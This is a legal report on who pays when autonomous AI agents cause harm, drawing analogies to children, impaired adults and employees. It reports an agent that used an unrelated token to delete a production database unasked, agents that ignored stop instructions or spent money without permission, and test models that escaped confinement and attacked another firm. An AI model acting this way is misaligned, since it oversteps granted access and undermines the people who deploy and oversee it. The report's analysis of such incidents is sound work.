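# Graded Responsibility in Law and Liability for Autonomous AI Agents

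## AI agents, the people behind them, and how liability works

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. This report covers liability for harm caused by AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set. Courts have long dealt with cases where the person who did the damage is not solely liable, or not liable at all, such as when a delivery driver hits a cyclist while at work or a small child breaks a window. Lawyers disagree about how far the rules for such cases can help with software. The report uses an April 2026 accident at a small American firm as a running example because it involved most of the legal difficulties and nobody was physically hurt.

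### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where engineers test changes away from the live system. The company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

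The agent hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail did not fit. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password between programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it used the token to send a single command to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the firm's data. Within nine seconds, the command erased the storage volume that held the live production database. PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, but it gave authority over everything in the account, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

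The backups disappeared from view along with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, and wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

Crane published that account on the Saturday, when the data still looked lost, but Railway kept separate disaster backups off site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that Railway restored the data within about 30 minutes of the two men making contact on the Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The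 lasting damage was therefore a weekend of disruption and a good deal of emergency work. That is a much smaller loss than three months of bookings, and damages would be based on the smaller loss.

The two firms give different accounts of the token. According to Crane, every Railway token was in effect a master key, and nothing warned customers of this. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens did exist, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick. Abdelwahab also conceded that a customer who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs.

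Crane also blamed Cursor, which had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and pointed out that PocketOS's project settings contained explicit safety rules. But PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and seems to have kept no recent backup outside Railway.

### Who stands behind an agent

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a policy report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes agents as systems that can achieve complex goals with limited direct supervision. The amount of supervision varies. A person may approve every step, approve only the risky ones, or look only at the finished work. Lawyers have begun to use "autonomy" to mean how far an agent acts without human approval between the instruction and the result.

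Autonomy in this sense depends much less on how capable the model is than on how people set up the agent. Cursor has a planning mode that is meant to limit the agent to reading files until a person approves its plan. With that mode off, the same model has more autonomy but the same ability. A thirty-year-old script that empties a folder every night without supervision is highly autonomous, though it can do almost nothing. An agent also may not behave as it was set up to. OpenAI built its Operator agent to get permission before irreversible steps such as payments, but Haykel recounts that in February 2025 it spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission.

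Several parties are involved between the making of a model and the harm someone suffers. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists seven kinds of actor. A slightly shorter list is enough for the PocketOS case.

| Role | What the role involves | In the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the underlying model | Anthropic |
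| Application developer | Builds an agent product on the model | Anysphere, the company behind Cursor |
| Cloud or tool provider | Runs the systems on which the agent acts | Railway |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work for its own purposes | PocketOS |
| User | Gives the agent its instructions | Whoever at PocketOS set the task |
| Third party | Suffers harm without having built, deployed or used the agent | The car rental firms and their customers |

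One organisation can fill several of these roles, and its role can change from one incident to the next. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists Cursor as a developer in the PocketOS deletion and as the deployer in an incident a year earlier, when the company's own customer-support bot invented a login policy and subscribers cancelled.

The rental firms could complain to PocketOS that the service failed because they had a contract with it, but they had none with Anysphere, Anthropic or Railway. A contract ordinarily binds only the people who made it, so whatever those companies agreed among themselves about risk gave the rental firms no rights. A customer left at the counter without a car was one step further removed from those companies. People at that distance generally have to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract.

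### The rules that turn harm into a duty to pay

Negligence is the usual basis for a tort claim. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant fell below the standard of care (the care a reasonable person in that position would have taken), that this failure caused the loss, and that a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of loss. A driver who runs into a cyclist while reading a text message meets all four conditions.

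With AI agents, the first difficulty tends to be foreseeability, because nobody specifies each step an agent takes. This difficulty is reduced because courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable and, as IMDA notes of Singapore law, do not require anyone to have foreseen exactly how it came about. Perhaps nobody at Railway or Anysphere pictured an agent finding a domain-management token in an unrelated file, but it is easier to foresee that a coding agent might destroy data. Crane lists earlier incidents with Cursor, including one in December 2025 in which an agent deleted files after the user had told it to stop. A lawyer for PocketOS would cite that list in court, and a lawyer for Anysphere would answer that PocketOS could have read it too.

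Another obstacle, not specific to AI, is that many common-law courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, where nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Courts may therefore refuse damages for a lost Saturday's business, and it is debatable whether a deleted database counts as damaged property.

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable without being at fault. In the standard example, the English case of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water burst from a landowner's reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine, and the landowner had to pay even though he had not been careless. The claimant must still show that the defendant's activity caused the harm.

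Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm that a defective product causes, as when a badly wired kettle gives its owner a shock. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) sets out the three kinds of defect in American law. A manufacturing defect is a fault in a single kettle, a design defect is a fault in every kettle of that model, and a warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions. For design defects, courts may ask whether a safer alternative design was available, which comes close to asking whether the maker took care, even though people often describe the whole regime as strict. Railway's dashboard would count against the company on this test, because it already used the safer design.

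It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a product. Haykel reports that American courts have usually treated standalone software as a service. The usual test for harm from services is negligence, which requires the victim to prove fault. Gabison and Xian think that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. If they are right, growing autonomy would move claims away from strict liability and towards negligence.

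Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another committed. A delivery company pays when its driver carelessly hits a pedestrian on the delivery round, even if the company chose, trained and supervised the driver carefully. The rule covers employees acting within the scope of their work and generally leaves out independent contractors. To tell the two apart, courts look at the contract and at how much control the company had. An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising someone, but these claims, called negligent hiring and negligent supervision, are based on ordinary fault rather than vicarious liability.

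An intervening act is a later act by someone else that ends the first actor's liability for what follows. For example, if a contractor leaves a trench unfenced and a stranger deliberately pushes a passer-by into it, the contractor may escape liability. Railway would probably have little success arguing that the agent's unrequested deletion was an intervening act between Railway's permissive token and the loss. The rule concerns acts by another responsible person, and an agent is not a person in law. Courts also tend to refuse the defence where the later event is the very thing the defendant should have guarded against, and limits on a token's powers are meant to stop whoever finds it from doing too much.

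Apportionment is the division of damages among several responsible parties. If two careless drivers injure a pedestrian, for example, a judge might assign 70% of the blame to one and 30% to the other. If the pedestrian was careless too, most courts reduce the award. In some places the pedestrian can collect the full sum from either driver, who must then recover the other's share, which matters a great deal when one driver has no money. Damages for the PocketOS deletion would be hard to divide. A narrower token, a delay on deletion, a working guardrail in Cursor, or a model that stopped and asked would each have prevented it. Because each failure was necessary to the result, a court could not determine each party's share from causation alone.

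### Capability, capacity, culpability and liability

Arguments about AI agents go wrong when one of these four words stands in for another.

Capability is what an agent can do, as measured by its performance on tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures it by how long the tasks take a person. Haykel cites METR's 2025 finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour, and that the task length was doubling roughly every seven months. Later models can do much longer tasks. The agent at PocketOS was capable in this sense, because it found a working credential and wrote a valid command to a system it had not been assigned to work on.

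Capacity is the understanding and self-control that the law requires before it holds an actor responsible. It differs from capability: a nine-year-old chess champion plays better than nearly every adult but still has the capacity of a nine-year-old. Culpability means being at fault and deserving blame. It requires both capacity and a failing, so an adult with full capacity who has done nothing wrong is not culpable. Liability is the duty to pay, and it can fall on someone who is not culpable, as it does on the delivery company.

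Crane's post understandably conflates several of these. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it generated a text that listed the safety rules it had broken and included the sentence "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it". Crane calls this a confession. A confession is evidence of culpability when it comes from someone with capacity who remembers what they did and why. Language models produce fluent explanations whether or not those explanations match the process that led to the action, so the text is weak evidence of what happened inside the model and no evidence that anyone was there to blame. It does show that the safety rules were in the material the agent was working from, which bears on whether Anysphere and Anthropic had built something that reliably follows such rules.

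People at Railway also had trouble choosing words for the agent. Abdelwahab writes that it "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", then in the next sentence calls it a next-word predictor doing what such machines do. Which of the rules above applies may depend on whether a court treats the agent like an employee, as in the first description, or like an appliance, as in the second.

### Whether liability should move as autonomy grows

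Existing liability rules work tolerably well when a person approves each of an agent's steps, because that person had the last chance to stop the harm and the agent looks like their tool. If the approvals are removed, this reason for holding the user or deployer responsible is weaker, though it may not disappear, because someone chose to remove them. The question for the rest of this report is whether liability should shift as an agent gains autonomy and, if so, to whom and on what grounds.

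Comparing an AI agent with a human employee shows a gap in current law. In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested escaped their confined environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who said that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken in, but that the law treats an agent doing the same thing very differently. Matthew Tokson, another law professor, said some people want strict liability for a company whose agent breaks out and causes damage, while others would ask whether the company was negligent or whether nobody could have foreseen the accident. Ryan Calo, also a law professor, thought companies would not be able to keep using surprise as a defence, since proving that such an incident could have been anticipated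 "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

Liability could move from the deployer to the developer and the application developer, on the ground that they shape how the agent behaves and the deployer mostly cannot. It could stay with the deployer, who decided how much to let the agent do unsupervised and who benefits from its work. Some writers would place part of it on the agent itself, which would first need legal status and assets to pay with. Or the law could leave the loss with whoever suffered it, as happens by default when a claim fails.

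People in a dispute tend to choose the ground for assigning responsibility that suits them. Cooper, in a statement to ABC News, called the agent a "rogue customer AI", which implies that PocketOS was responsible for it. Crane called the event a Cursor failure and a Railway failure. The grounds also conflict when nobody is being self-serving. Railway changed its deletion rule within days, so it could probably have prevented this loss more easily than anyone else in the chain, but it had neither built the agent nor put it to work.

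## How the law treats children, adults with impaired capacity, and their supervisors

Courts have dealt for centuries with people who cause damage without fully understanding or controlling what they do. A small child may throw a stone at a window, or a man with dementia may wander onto a railway line. A judge must decide whether the person who did the damage has to pay, and whether someone who should have been looking after them has to pay as well or instead. Countries combine these two kinds of liability in quite different ways. The combination matters for AI agents because an agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so only the supervisor's liability can provide compensation.

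### Children

American judges often look for guidance to the Restatements, summaries of the common law drafted by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, in the volume on physical and emotional harm, a child under five cannot be negligent. An older child is negligent only if they took less care than a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. However, a child engaged in a dangerous activity that is characteristic of adults, such as driving a car, is held to the same standard as an adult.

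Utah's Supreme Court adopted the under-five rule in 2016 in *Nielsen v. Bell* (FindLaw). A boy aged four years and nine months threw a rubber toy dolphin at his babysitter and hit her in the eye. She had previously had a cornea transplant, and she lost all sight in that eye. She sued the parents for negligent supervision but conceded that she had no evidence against them. She also sued the boy, but the court held that he was too young to be negligent, so she recovered nothing from him or his parents.

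The majority reasoned that children under five have little ability to foresee harm or control their impulses, so they seldom deserve blame and the threat of damages seldom deters them. It also saw a practical problem with trying the question case by case, because the child would testify years later about a state of mind they had since outgrown.

Other states have different rules. About a dozen follow the Illinois rule, under which children below seven are incapable of negligence, those from seven to fourteen are presumed incapable unless the other side proves otherwise, and older teenagers are presumed capable. A few states have no fixed age. The dissent in the Utah case called the five-year line armchair psychology and proposed a fixed exemption only below three and a rebuttable one from three to seven, because most children can plan and restrain themselves by about eight. The majority and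 the dissent both used age as a proxy for capacity, which works fairly well because most children develop in roughly the same order. A court could not infer an AI model's capacity from its version number in the same way.

The reasoning behind the adult-activity exception applies better to AI agents. In *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), a 12-year-old driving a motorboat injured someone in another boat, and Minnesota's Supreme Court applied the adult standard. The court reasoned that people who see children playing can expect childish behaviour and keep clear, but they cannot tell who is driving an approaching boat or car. Similarly, someone who receives an email or a command from an AI agent often cannot tell that an agent sent it. Under this reasoning, a company that gives an agent a professional's tasks has no excuse for providing less than professional care.

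English judges have set no minimum age for negligence. In *Mullin v Richards* (1998), two 15-year-old schoolgirls were fencing with plastic rulers when one ruler snapped and a fragment blinded one of them in one eye. The Court of Appeal asked what a reasonable 15-year-old would have foreseen, and the claim failed. According to CaseMine's summary, the school had neither banned nor warned against this kind of play, and there was no record of earlier injuries.

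The same court went a little further in *Orchard v Lee* (2009), in which a 13-year-old playing tag ran backwards into a lunchtime supervisor and badly hurt her. The trial judge had asked whether a sensible 13-year-old would have realised there was a risk of injury. According to New Law Journal's law report, Lord Justice Waller thought this test was too broad, since almost any playground game carries some risk. A boy who was playing normally and breaking no rules should not be liable. The report also quotes Waller as saying that "Parents and schools are there to control children".

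Section 828 of the German Civil Code sets age bands for children's responsibility for damage. A child under seven is never responsible. A child aged seven to nine is not responsible for accidents involving motor vehicles or railways unless they caused the injury on purpose. Parliament added this band in 2002 because children of that age misjudge speed and distance in traffic. In 2004, the Federal Court of Justice refused to apply it to a nine-year-old whose scooter hit a parked car. In all other cases, anyone aged seven to seventeen is responsible unless they lacked the insight needed to recognise their responsibility.

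That last test concerns only insight. A ten-year-old who knew that throwing stones at cars was wrong but could not resist doing it still had the required insight. German judges consider impulsiveness later, when they ask whether a typical child of that age would have behaved better.

### Adults with impaired capacity

Most of the allowances that negligence law makes for children end at adulthood. Under section 11(c) of the Restatement (Third), a court ignores a mental or emotional disability when it decides whether someone was negligent, unless that person is a child. An adult with the understanding of a six-year-old therefore has to meet the standard of an ordinary adult. Under the same section, a court does consider physical disability. It compares a blind pedestrian with a careful blind pedestrian, and it excuses a driver who has a heart attack that they had no reason to expect.

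The rule that people with mental disabilities are liable for harm they cause is older than the idea that liability requires fault. *Gould v. American Family Mutual Insurance Company* (Bradley, 1996), a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, traces the rule to an English case of 1616, when liability for direct injury was strict. American judges kept it after fault became the normal requirement for liability, and they gave three reasons. The first was that if one of two innocent people must bear a loss, it should be the one who caused it. The second was that liability gives relatives who hope to inherit a motive to restrain the person. The third was that a defence of insanity would tempt defendants to fake it.

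The second reason assumes that the person has property and that somebody else cares what happens to it. An AI agent has neither property nor heirs, so a judgment against it would give nobody a reason to restrain it. The worry about fakery does apply to AI agents, though. If a company could escape liability by showing that its agent had malfunctioned inexplicably, many companies would falsely claim that theirs had.

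Wisconsin had earlier opened a narrow exception to the rule in *Breunig v. American Family Insurance* (Hallows, 1970). Erma Veith was driving home when she came to believe that God had taken hold of the steering wheel. She saw a truck coming and accelerated, expecting to fly as Batman does, and hit it. The court accepted that a driver has a defence if mental illness strikes as suddenly and with as little warning as a heart attack. The illness must also have destroyed either the driver's understanding of the duty to drive carefully or the ability to control the car.

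Veith's insurer still lost, because she had been having religious visions since the previous August and had told her daughter about them, so the jury could infer that she had some warning of what might happen when she drove. Two jurors disagreed. During deliberations, the jury asked the judge whether finding Veith not negligent would leave Breunig, the truck driver, without compensation, which suggests that the jurors were not considering fault alone. The emphasis on forewarning would also suit claims about AI agents, because it focuses on what people knew before they set the agent running rather than on the agent's state during the accident.

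In *Gould*, Bradley confined the *Breunig* exception to sudden illness. Mental impairments vary widely in type and degree, and the court did not want every negligence trial to become an inquiry into them. But it also held that someone in an institution who cannot control or appreciate their conduct is not liable to paid carers whom they injure. Roland Monicken, who had Alzheimer's disease and lived in a secure dementia unit, had knocked down the head nurse when she touched his elbow to guide him out of another patient's room. None of the three reasons for holding mentally impaired people liable applied. The nurse had taken on a known risk, the family had already done all it could to restrain Monicken, and no one would fake Alzheimer's for years to avoid a lawsuit. A stranger whom Monicken had knocked down in the street would have had a much stronger claim.

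England's leading case is *Dunnage v Randall*, described in the UK Human Rights Blog's *How mad must you be, not to be responsible for your actions?* (2015). During a severe episode of paranoid schizophrenia, Vince arrived at his nephew's home with a can of petrol and a lighter. The nephew tried to drag him clear, but Vince lit the petrol. Vince died, and the nephew was seriously burned. The nephew sued Vince's estate, though the money would come from Vince's household insurer.

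The psychiatrists agreed that Vince's delusions had left him unable to control his actions. The trial judge therefore dismissed the claim, but the Court of Appeal reversed. Lord Justice Vos said that the standard of care should not vary with a defendant's personal characteristics and that the exception for children should not be extended. Only an incapacity that removed all responsibility would excuse an adult, and Vince had still acted, though irrationally. Lady Justice Arden described liability as a condition of being able to move freely in society despite schizophrenia.

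The insurance policy covered only accidental injury. Vince had lost the ability to make choices, so in Arden's view he could not have intended the injury, and it was accidental. His illness did not excuse him from liability, but the insurer had to pay. In practice, the court's strict reading of the standard of care meant that the nephew received compensation even though Vince was hardly to blame in any ordinary sense.

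German law starts from the opposite rule. Under section 827 of the Civil Code, a person whose mental disturbance rules out the free exercise of will is not responsible for the damage they do, unless they brought the state on themselves by drinking or something similar. But if no supervisor can be made to pay, section 829 requires a person who escaped responsibility through age or mental state to pay as far as fairness demands, given both sides' circumstances. They keep enough to live on and to support their dependants. A wealthy man who injures a poor neighbour during a psychotic episode may have to pay under this section, but he probably would not if he were poor and the neighbour wealthy. The German courts have held that a voluntary liability policy is not enough by itself to create the duty, so under German law Vince's nephew might have recovered nothing from him, even if Vince was insured.

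### Understanding and self-control in criminal and contract law

Criminal courts excuse many of the people whom civil courts hold liable. In England, a defendant is not guilty by reason of insanity if, because of a mental disorder, they did not know what they were doing or did not know that it was wrong. This test dates from the M'Naghten case of 1843, and lawyers call it a cognitive test because both parts concern understanding. A volitional test covers defendants who knew that the act was wrong but could not control themselves.

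The Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes, includes both tests. Congress dropped the volitional test from federal law in 1984, two years after a jury acquitted John Hinckley of shooting President Reagan. Critics of that test had argued that psychiatrists cannot reliably tell whether a person could not resist an impulse or just did not resist it.

Software can also recite a rule without following it. For example, the agent at PocketOS listed the safety rules it had just broken.

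Criminal and civil law can treat the same person's responsibility very differently. In 2019 Alexander Lewis-Ranwell killed three elderly men during a psychotic episode, delusionally believing that they were paedophiles, and a jury found him not guilty of murder by reason of insanity. He then sued the organisations responsible for his care in police custody in the days before the killings, saying that they should have arranged a mental health assessment. He wanted compensation for his detention in hospital and cover for any claims by the dead men's families. The UK Supreme Court unanimously barred the claim because it rested on his own unlawful killings, according to the summary of *Lewis-Ranwell (Respondent) v G4S Health Services (UK) Ltd and others (Appellants)* (2026).

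The Court of Appeal had treated a claim of this kind as barred only if the claimant was criminally responsible. The Supreme Court rejected that view, according to the University of Kent's *Acquitted but Denied*. The judges said that criminal law needs a sharp line between people who are responsible and people who are not, but that mental illness is a spectrum and civil courts need not use the same line. NHS Resolution's *Case of Note* points out that Lewis-Ranwell remained liable to his victims for battery regardless of the jury's verdict. He could therefore owe damages for the deaths without being guilty of a crime, and he could not recover that money from the people who might have prevented the deaths.

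In contract law, incapacity usually protects the person who has it. An American under 18 can cancel most contracts, other than those for necessities such as food and lodging. Under section 15 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an adult can do the same if mental illness left them unable to understand the transaction, or if it left them unable to act reasonably and the other party had reason to know of their condition. In Germany, a contract made by a child under seven is void, and one made by an older child normally needs a parent's consent.

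The usual explanation for why contract law differs from tort law here is that the other party to a contract chose to deal with someone with limited capacity and had a chance to assess them, while a passer-by hit by a stone had no such choice. On that reasoning, a business that knowingly negotiates with another firm's AI agent has a weaker claim to legal protection than a customer waiting for a hire car who did not know that a coding agent was involved.

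### When parents and other supervisors pay

Parents in England and most of the United States are not liable for a child's wrongs simply because they are the parents. The victim must prove negligent supervision, meaning that the parent knew or should have known that the child needed controlling, had the chance to control the child, and failed to take reasonable care. The Utah babysitter could not support such a claim. Nearly every American state also has a statute that makes parents pay for damage their children cause deliberately, usually up to a fixed cap.

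Institutions that look after children owe a similar duty. In *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955), a four-year-old got out of a nursery school and onto a busy road, and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him. The House of Lords held the education authority liable because it could not explain how so small a child had been able to get out. Nobody suggested that the boy was at fault, and his lack of fault made the authority's duty stricter.

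A related claim, negligent entrustment, concerns handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to an unlicensed 14-year-old. Liability can depend heavily on the instructions given with the item, as two English cases about fathers and guns show. In *Donaldson v McNiven* (1952), a father let his 13-year-old keep an air rifle on the boy's promise to fire it only in the cellar. The boy took it outside and injured a small child, but the father was not liable because he had good reason to trust the promise. In *Newton v Edgerley* (1959), a father gave his 12-year-old a shotgun and told him not to take it off the farm or use it around other children. The boy disobeyed, and the father was liable because he should have foreseen this and taught the boy to handle the gun safely around other people.

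PocketOS's position, with its written safety rules and exposed token, looks more like these cases than like a lapse in supervision. Whether the rules would count as reasonable care depends on how far a sensible firm could rely on an agent to follow them, which depends on past performance, as it did with the two boys. A court could find that the firm had been careless in how it ran its software without relying on the doctrine of entrustment, which concerns things given to people.

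German law makes the victim's task easier by placing the burden of proving proper supervision on the supervisor, who is much better placed to say what happened. Under section 832 of the Civil Code, anyone legally obliged to supervise a minor, or a person who needs supervision because of their mental or physical condition, must pay for the damage that person unlawfully causes. The supervisor is not liable if they prove that they supervised properly or that proper supervision would not have prevented the damage.

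France has the strictest rule. Parents with parental authority are liable for damage their minor children cause, even if they supervised them well. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, settled this in the *Bertrand* case of 1997, in which a 12-year-old on a bicycle collided with a motorcycle. Parents can avoid liability only by proving an unforeseeable and unavoidable outside event or fault by the victim. The child need not have done anything wrong. In a 1984 case in which a seven-year-old shot an arrow that put out a playmate's eye, the court held that it was enough for the child's act to have directly caused the harm. Household insurance normally covers the parents' liability, which is a large part of why the rule is manageable for French families.

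In Japan, a supervisor's liability depends on the supervised person not being liable. Articles 712 and 713 of the Japanese Civil Code excuse from liability minors and mentally impaired people who lack the capacity to appreciate their responsibility. Article 714 makes whoever has a legal duty to supervise them liable instead, unless the supervisor met that duty or the damage would have happened anyway. For a long time, parents hardly ever succeeded with that defence. In 2015, however, the Supreme Court accepted it from the parents of an 11-year-old who had been practising free kicks in a school playground. The ball went into the road, and an elderly motorcyclist fell while avoiding it and later died.

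A year later the same court decided a case about a man with dementia. In December 2007, the 91-year-old left his home in Aichi prefecture while his 85-year-old wife was dozing. He got onto the tracks at a nearby station, where a train killed him. The railway company, JR Tokai, claimed about 7.2 million yen from the family for the disruption. The trial court ordered the wife and the eldest son to pay all of it, and the appeal court ordered the wife alone to pay half. In March 2016 the Supreme Court rejected the entire claim.

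The court held that being a spouse or an eldest son does not by itself create a legal duty to supervise. A relative can take on an equivalent duty by actually managing the person's life, but the man's wife needed care herself and his son lived far away, so neither had done so. The man's own lack of capacity ruled out a claim against his estate, which left the railway to bear the loss. A railway company can absorb a loss of 7.2 million yen, but a pedestrian whom the man had knocked down might not have been able to cover the costs of a broken hip. In 2019 the city of Kobe began to insure residents with dementia against such claims, funded by a small addition to local tax.

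### One broken window

Suppose someone throws a stone without looking and breaks a shop window. They live with family, who supervised them as well as the law required. The table shows who pays the shop, depending on who threw the stone.

| Who threw the stone | United States, under the Restatement | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 4 | Nobody | Nobody, unless fairness requires payment from the child's own property | The parents |
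| Child of 9 | The child, if a careful nine-year-old would not have thrown it | The child, if they had the necessary insight and a typical nine-year-old would have been more careful | The parents, together with the child if at fault |
| 16-year-old | The 16-year-old, by the standard of a careful 16-year-old | The 16-year-old, on the same test as the child of nine | The parents, together with the 16-year-old if at fault |
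| Adult with dementia | The adult, with no allowance for the dementia | Nobody if the dementia ruled out free will, unless fairness requires payment | The adult |

If the parents had been careless, they would also be liable for the children under American and German law. The shopkeeper would have to prove the carelessness in the United States but not in Germany. A careless relative's liability for the adult would depend largely on whether the relative had a legal duty to supervise, as it did in Aichi. In France, the adult pays because a 1968 provision requires people to compensate for damage they cause while mentally disturbed. If the adult lived in a French care institution that controlled their daily life, the institution would probably pay, under a 1991 decision about a disabled man who set fire to a forest.

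A nine-year-old is unlikely to have the money to pay a court judgment. American household insurance policies often cover a child's negligence, which probably explains why people sue children as young as four. In Germany, a claim against a child has some value because a creditor has 30 years to enforce a judgment. A child who breaks a window can end up paying for it out of adult wages.

### Why the supervisor's duty shrinks

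Parents may supervise a child less closely as the child grows up. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided two claims about boys of five and seven who had scratched parked cars while playing outside. It held that parents of a five-year-old should check on the child about every half hour. A normally developed seven-year-old could go longer without a check, as long as the parents knew in broad terms what he was doing.

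By a child's early teens, parents can meet their duty of supervision with little more than a conversation. Kluwer Copyright Blog (2012) describes a section 832 claim against a father for not instructing his son, who had shared music files, about the dangers of the internet and of file-sharing in particular. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim, holding that parents of a generally obedient 13-year-old do enough by telling him that file-sharing is illegal and forbidding it. They do not have to monitor his computer unless there is some sign that he is disobeying.

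As children get older, the law holds their parents liable less readily, and a victim might object that the damage is the same. Part of the justification is that the children themselves become responsible. In Germany, a five-year-old is never responsible, but a 13-year-old usually is. Where parent and child are both liable to the victim, section 840 of the Civil Code provides that, between the two of them, the child alone bears the cost. In Japan, the shift from parent to child is clearer still, because article 714, which covers parents' liability, applies only where the child is not liable.

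The child's liability does not grow in close step with the relaxing of the parents' duty. The Utah babysitter had no claim against the parents, who had been careful, or the boy, who was too young to be liable. The supervisor in *Orchard v Lee* had no claim against a 13-year-old who was old enough to be negligent but had behaved normally for his age. Judges also don't usually cite the child's growing liability as their reason for relaxing the parents' duty. German judges mostly cite the child's need to learn independence, which the Civil Code requires parents to respect. The child's liability seems more like a condition that makes the relaxed duty tolerable for everyone else.

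An AI agent meets neither condition. If it becomes more reliable, its deployer can reasonably argue that it needs fewer checks, but the agent does not become answerable, and a company's wish to save on checking is not much like a child's need to grow up. Suppose an agent harms someone once in every 1,000 jobs, and an improved version does so once in every 10,000. If the deployer then gives it ten times as many jobs, there are as many victims as before. If the improvement has also made it reasonable to stop checking each job, victims who could once have shown careless supervision no longer can, and they still have no claim against the agent.

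People harmed by an agent may have other claims, for instance against the developer for a defective product, so copying the rules for parents would not necessarily leave them with nothing. The entrustment cases also point towards more care, because the supervisor's duty grows with the danger of what is handed over, and deployers tend to give more capable agents access to more. A firm might reasonably stop reading every line its agent writes but still have to deny the agent access to the account's master key.

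French law is difficult to reconcile with the idea that a supervisor's liability shrinks because the child becomes answerable. A French 16-year-old is fully capable of fault, yet the parents are still liable on the same terms as when the child was four. The decline is therefore a choice that Germany, Japan and the common-law countries have made, and the French system works without it. The French rule is workable because it treats parents as guarantors for the child rather than penalizing them for poor supervision, and because insurers spread the cost.

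Even in France, the parents' guarantee ends when the child turns 18 and must pay alone. A similar rule for AI agents would have to omit that age limit and specify who takes the parents' place. French parents raise the child and live with the results, whereas the firm that trains an AI model and the firm that deploys it are usually unconnected.

German law has a rule for something that acts on its own but never becomes legally responsible for its actions. Under section 833 of the Civil Code, the keeper of an animal is liable for the injuries and damage it causes, however old or well trained it is. A pet owner is liable even if they were careful. But the keeper of a domestic animal used for a profession or livelihood, such as a farmer's cow or a security firm's dog, can avoid liability by showing proper supervision. If judges extended this distinction to software, the more lenient rule would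 cover most AI agents, because most deployers use them for work.

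## Employers' liability and its extension to AI agents

Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer avoids tort liability for damage by a worker if it proves that it chose and supervised the worker properly. Farmers have much the same defence, but English and American employers do not. Several writers on AI want to apply the stricter English and American rule to AI agents. Courts developed that rule for people who use their own judgement on a business's behalf, and the victim does not have to find out which manager made a mistake.

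### How an employer becomes liable

Lawyers call the rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". A claim under it requires a wrong by the employee. If a delivery driver took every reasonable precaution and hit a cyclist anyway, the employer isn't liable under this rule. The victim has to prove that the employee was at fault, but not that the employer was. This requirement causes problems when software takes the employee's place.

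The wrongdoer must also be an employee. The traditional test is whether the hirer controls, or has the right to control, how the worker does the job as well as what the job is. In unclear cases, courts also look at who supplies the tools, how long the arrangement lasts and whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business. A plumber called to fix a leak decides how to fix it and is an independent contractor, so the caller is normally not liable if the plumber floods the flat below. A hirer can still be liable for choosing an obviously incompetent contractor, and for a few kinds of dangerous work where the law does not let the hirer pass responsibility to someone else.

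The wrong must also fall within the scope of employment. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, which covers people who act for others, excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Lawyers traditionally call this a "frolic", a term from *Joel v Morison* (1834). A servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian in a part of London where, the master said, it never went on his business. Baron Parke told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had made a detour while on the master's business, but not if he was on a frolic of his own. The jury found the master liable.

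Disobeying orders does not usually count as a frolic. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, although the company's printed instructions forbade it. The company was still liable because the driver was doing his job, though badly. If disobedience ended an employer's liability, any employer could avoid liability by printing a list of rules.

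Courts have more difficulty with employees who do harm for their own reasons. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock and flooded its tanks. This did not serve the Coast Guard, but the government had to pay because drunken sailors returning from shore leave are a risk that comes with running ships. By contrast, the UK Supreme Court held in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020) that the supermarket was not liable when an auditor with a grudge published his colleagues' payroll data to hurt it.

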